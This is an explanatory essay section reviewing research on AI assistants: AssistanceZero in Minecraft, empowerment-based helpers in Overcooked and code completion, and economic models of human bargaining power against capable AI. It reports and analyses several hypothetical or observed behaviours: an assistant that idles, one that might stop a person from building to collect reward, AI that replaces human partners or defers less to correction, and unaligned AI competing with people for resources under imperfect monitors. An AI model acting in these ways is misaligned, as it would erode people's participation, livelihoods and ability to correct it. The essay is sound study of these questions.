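For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger game based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point when either changes a block correctly and lose a point when either changes one incorrectly.

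The capability gap runs in both directions here. When the researchers trained an agent with PPO and showed it the plan, it finished 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 percent. But an assistant trained with the same method on the shared reward, without seeing the plan, built almost nothing:

| Assistant | Share of the house that the assistant built | Simulated person's building actions |
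|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO, with memory of past steps | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO, without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| PPO, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| The same, plus a bonus for correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation closely resembles the idling trap. The reward was noisy because it depended partly on what the person did. Early in training, the assistant could learn most clearly that its own changes were usually wrong, so it learned to leave the blocks alone. It could potentially build fast, which shows that an agent can become idle for lack of information even when it has the skill.

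Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero instead learns separately to predict the plan and the person's next actions. It searches possible moves, much as a chess program does, and picks those that should earn the most shared reward. This got the assistant to contribute while keeping the reward fully shared, so its main problem was learning what the person wanted.

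Real players built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the human expert 4.0 and the imitator 1.7. Players were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

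The study counts a fall in the person's actions as a benefit, which makes sense if people just want the house finished. An assistant that did everything would score best on this measure. The helpfulness ratings are only a partial check because they don't show how much of the building people wanted to do themselves.

### Rewarding a person's influence

An assistant can also help without working out what the person wants, if a designer trains it to increase the person's empowerment, or influence over what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses the objective

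E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(a_H; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

where I is mutual information, a_H is the person's action, s⁺ is a later state and γ discounts the future. If a person is equally likely to go through any of four doors and each leads to a different room, the choice provides 2 bits of information about where they will end up. If boxes block all four doors, it provides none. An assistant that moves the boxes therefore increases its reward without knowing which room the person wants.

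The researchers tested the method in *Overcooked* with a network that imitates human players. Across three kitchens, teams with the empowerment assistant scored 21 to 40 percent more than teams with an assistant that moved at random. An assistant that tried to infer the reward did about as well as the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third. In one recorded episode, the empowerment assistant left a nearly full pot alone and added an onion to the one its partner had just started filling. This behavior contrasts with that of the *Overcooked* agents that ignored most of what people left on the counter, but it is a single example with a simulated partner. The study didn't measure how well the assistant could cook alone, so the size of any capability gap is unknown.

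People don't always want more influence. The paper gives the example of a couple who have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only protected their options might discourage them from having the child. Increasing one person's influence can also reduce someone else's, as the experiment with bystanders showed.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. They reason that a programmer who is writing predictable code has little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that part and stop when a real decision comes up. They take existing programs and train the assistant on the longest continuation that satisfies

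−log π̂(continuation | code so far) < η

where π̂ is a language model's estimate of how likely the continuation is, and η is a limit that the designer sets.

In simulation, assistants with 8 or 14 billion parameters helped larger models, with 27 or 70 billion, that stood in for human programmers. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 17.6 percent of problems with an 8-billion-parameter assistant trained this way, compared with 7.0 percent with the best alternative assistant. The reported results don't include a run in which the larger model worked alone, so some of the improvement may come from the assistant interrupting less.

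The researchers also tested two assistants with 18 people. One had the new training, and the other was an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Fourteen people preferred the trained assistant, even though participants accepted fewer suggestions from it on average. It made 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.1 percent, or roughly 17. The untrained model made 333 per person, of which they accepted 6.2 percent, or roughly 21. The researchers don't report whether people finished more of the task with the trained assistant.

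This method may work less well with a much stronger AI. The limit used in the simulations lets the assistant keep writing as long as the whole continuation has a probability of at least about 80 percent. A model that predicts each piece of text with 98 percent confidence can write about 11 pieces before it reaches that limit. At 99.8 percent confidence it can write about 110, including choices the programmer might have wanted to make. A stronger model can confidently predict a choice even when the programmer cares a great deal about it.

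### Four conditional predictions

Together with the experiments in earlier sections, these models suggest what to expect in four situations:

| Situation | Prediction | Tested | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can finish alone | It does most of the work and takes little account of what people offer | In *Overcooked* and, in part, *Honor of Kings* | To real work and much stronger AI |
| The task requires human input | It works with the person, but gains if it can replace them | The first part, in divided kitchens | The second part |
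| The AI is unsure of the goal | It learns from the person, and defers less as its judgement improves | Learning from corrections, in Minecraft | The decline in deference |
| People value taking part | It takes over unless the reward counts their participation | In *Honor of Kings*, with a reward that researchers designed | To an AI that works out this preference for itself |

The first prediction becomes stronger as the AI improves. A person who would succeed half the time alone adds only 0.05 percentage points to the success rate of an AI that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, so almost any delay or collision would outweigh their help. However, the evidence for this prediction comes from games, where the capability gap was only part of the reason agents left people out. The *Honor of Kings* agents also left out players of their own level.

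When a task requires human input, the reward gives the AI as much reason to stop needing the person as to help them succeed. In the earlier example, both must succeed, and the AI does so 95 percent of the time and the person 30 percent. Training the person to 60 percent would double the team's success rate to 57 percent. If the AI learned to do the person's part as well as its own, the team would succeed about 90 percent of the time. In the divided kitchens, the agent couldn't get past the counter, so those experiments can't show whether it would choose to help its partner or replace them.

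The off-switch calculation implies that an AI that is unsure of the goal should stop deferring first on familiar decisions with little at stake, and last on unfamiliar ones where a mistake would be serious. *AssistanceZero* had no off switch, and its players couldn't veto the assistant's moves in advance. The experiment therefore tested whether an assistant can learn from people, but not how long it would let them overrule it.

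The last prediction depends on how the AI weighs a preference it isn't sure about. In the narrow kitchen, the strong cook alone earned 200 points and the two cooks together earned 180. Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability r that the weak cook values taking part at 50 points. Cooking together then has an expected value of 180 + 50r, which is more than 200 if r is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, learning the weak cook's preference first would raise the expected reward from 200 to 212, so the AI should ask if asking lowers the reward by less than 12 points. If the reward counts only soup, the AI has no reason to ask. *AssistanceZero* doesn't test this either, because its reward counted only blocks.

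### Will people keep their bargaining power?

Some researchers ask a similar question about whole economies. Their arguments are about bargaining and institutions and don't depend on how developers train an AI with rewards.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's payoff is

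(1 − α) × (what it produces for its own goal) + α × (the human payoff)

where α is its alignment with humans. If α is 1, the two parties have a shared reward and no conflict. If α is 0, the AI leaves resources to humans only because it needs what they supply or because they could otherwise impose costs on it.

Suppose technology lets people produce five times as much from the same resources, so that they need 20 percent of those resources to be as well off as before AI. If the AI could produce 70 percent as much without humans as with them, it would give up at most 30 percent of resources for their help, and both sides could gain. If it could produce 90 percent as much without them, it would give up at most 10 percent. People would then be worse off than before, unless they could threaten the AI with losses large enough to make up the difference. Even when both sides could gain, an AI with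 most of the bargaining power may give people only enough to keep them working.

An AI that no longer needs people and has nothing to fear from them will leave them enough only if it is sufficiently aligned. With the same 20 percent, Mohseni's formula gives a minimum alignment α of 0.24 if the AI's capability is 1, 0.76 if it is 10, and 0.97 if it is 100. These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, and the rise towards 1 assumes that the AI's use for resources grows without limit. If its goals are easily satisfied, or if human productivity grows as fast as AI capability, the required alignment stays below a fixed level.

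Mohseni also argues that alignment needs enforcement, because AI systems that keep more resources can spread faster than those that share. Suppose aligned systems leave people 20 percent of their resources and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems. Monitors would then have to take at least 40 percent of the resources of each misaligned system they catch to stop them from spreading.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about institutions, which they call "gradual disempowerment". As Mohseni summarises it, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation would end that reliance. The divided kitchen is a small-scale analogy, since the agent there took far more account of people because it couldn't make soup without them.

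Others expect people to remain useful. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues from comparative advantage that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Smith allows for an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, since it might then be profitable to take resources that people need to live. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that the economy may keep creating new tasks for people. Barnett, by contrast, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

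Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, but their contribution must be worth more than the resources they live on. They also need to be hard to replace. If several groups offer the same input, competition drives down what each receives, even if the AI depends heavily on that input. In response to Barnett, Mohseni accepts that people lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without taking what they have, but expects an AI with unlimited goals to compete for their land and energy.

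The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether AI will keep needing something that only people can supply, and whether it will compete with them for the same resources. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes less dependent on people as it grows more capable, but the model doesn't establish this. Experiments with soup, houses and code can't settle either question. Even in Mohseni's model, people may need more than resources to be better off than before. If they also value being able to correct the AI, it must care enough about them to accept correction, however modest its own goals are.
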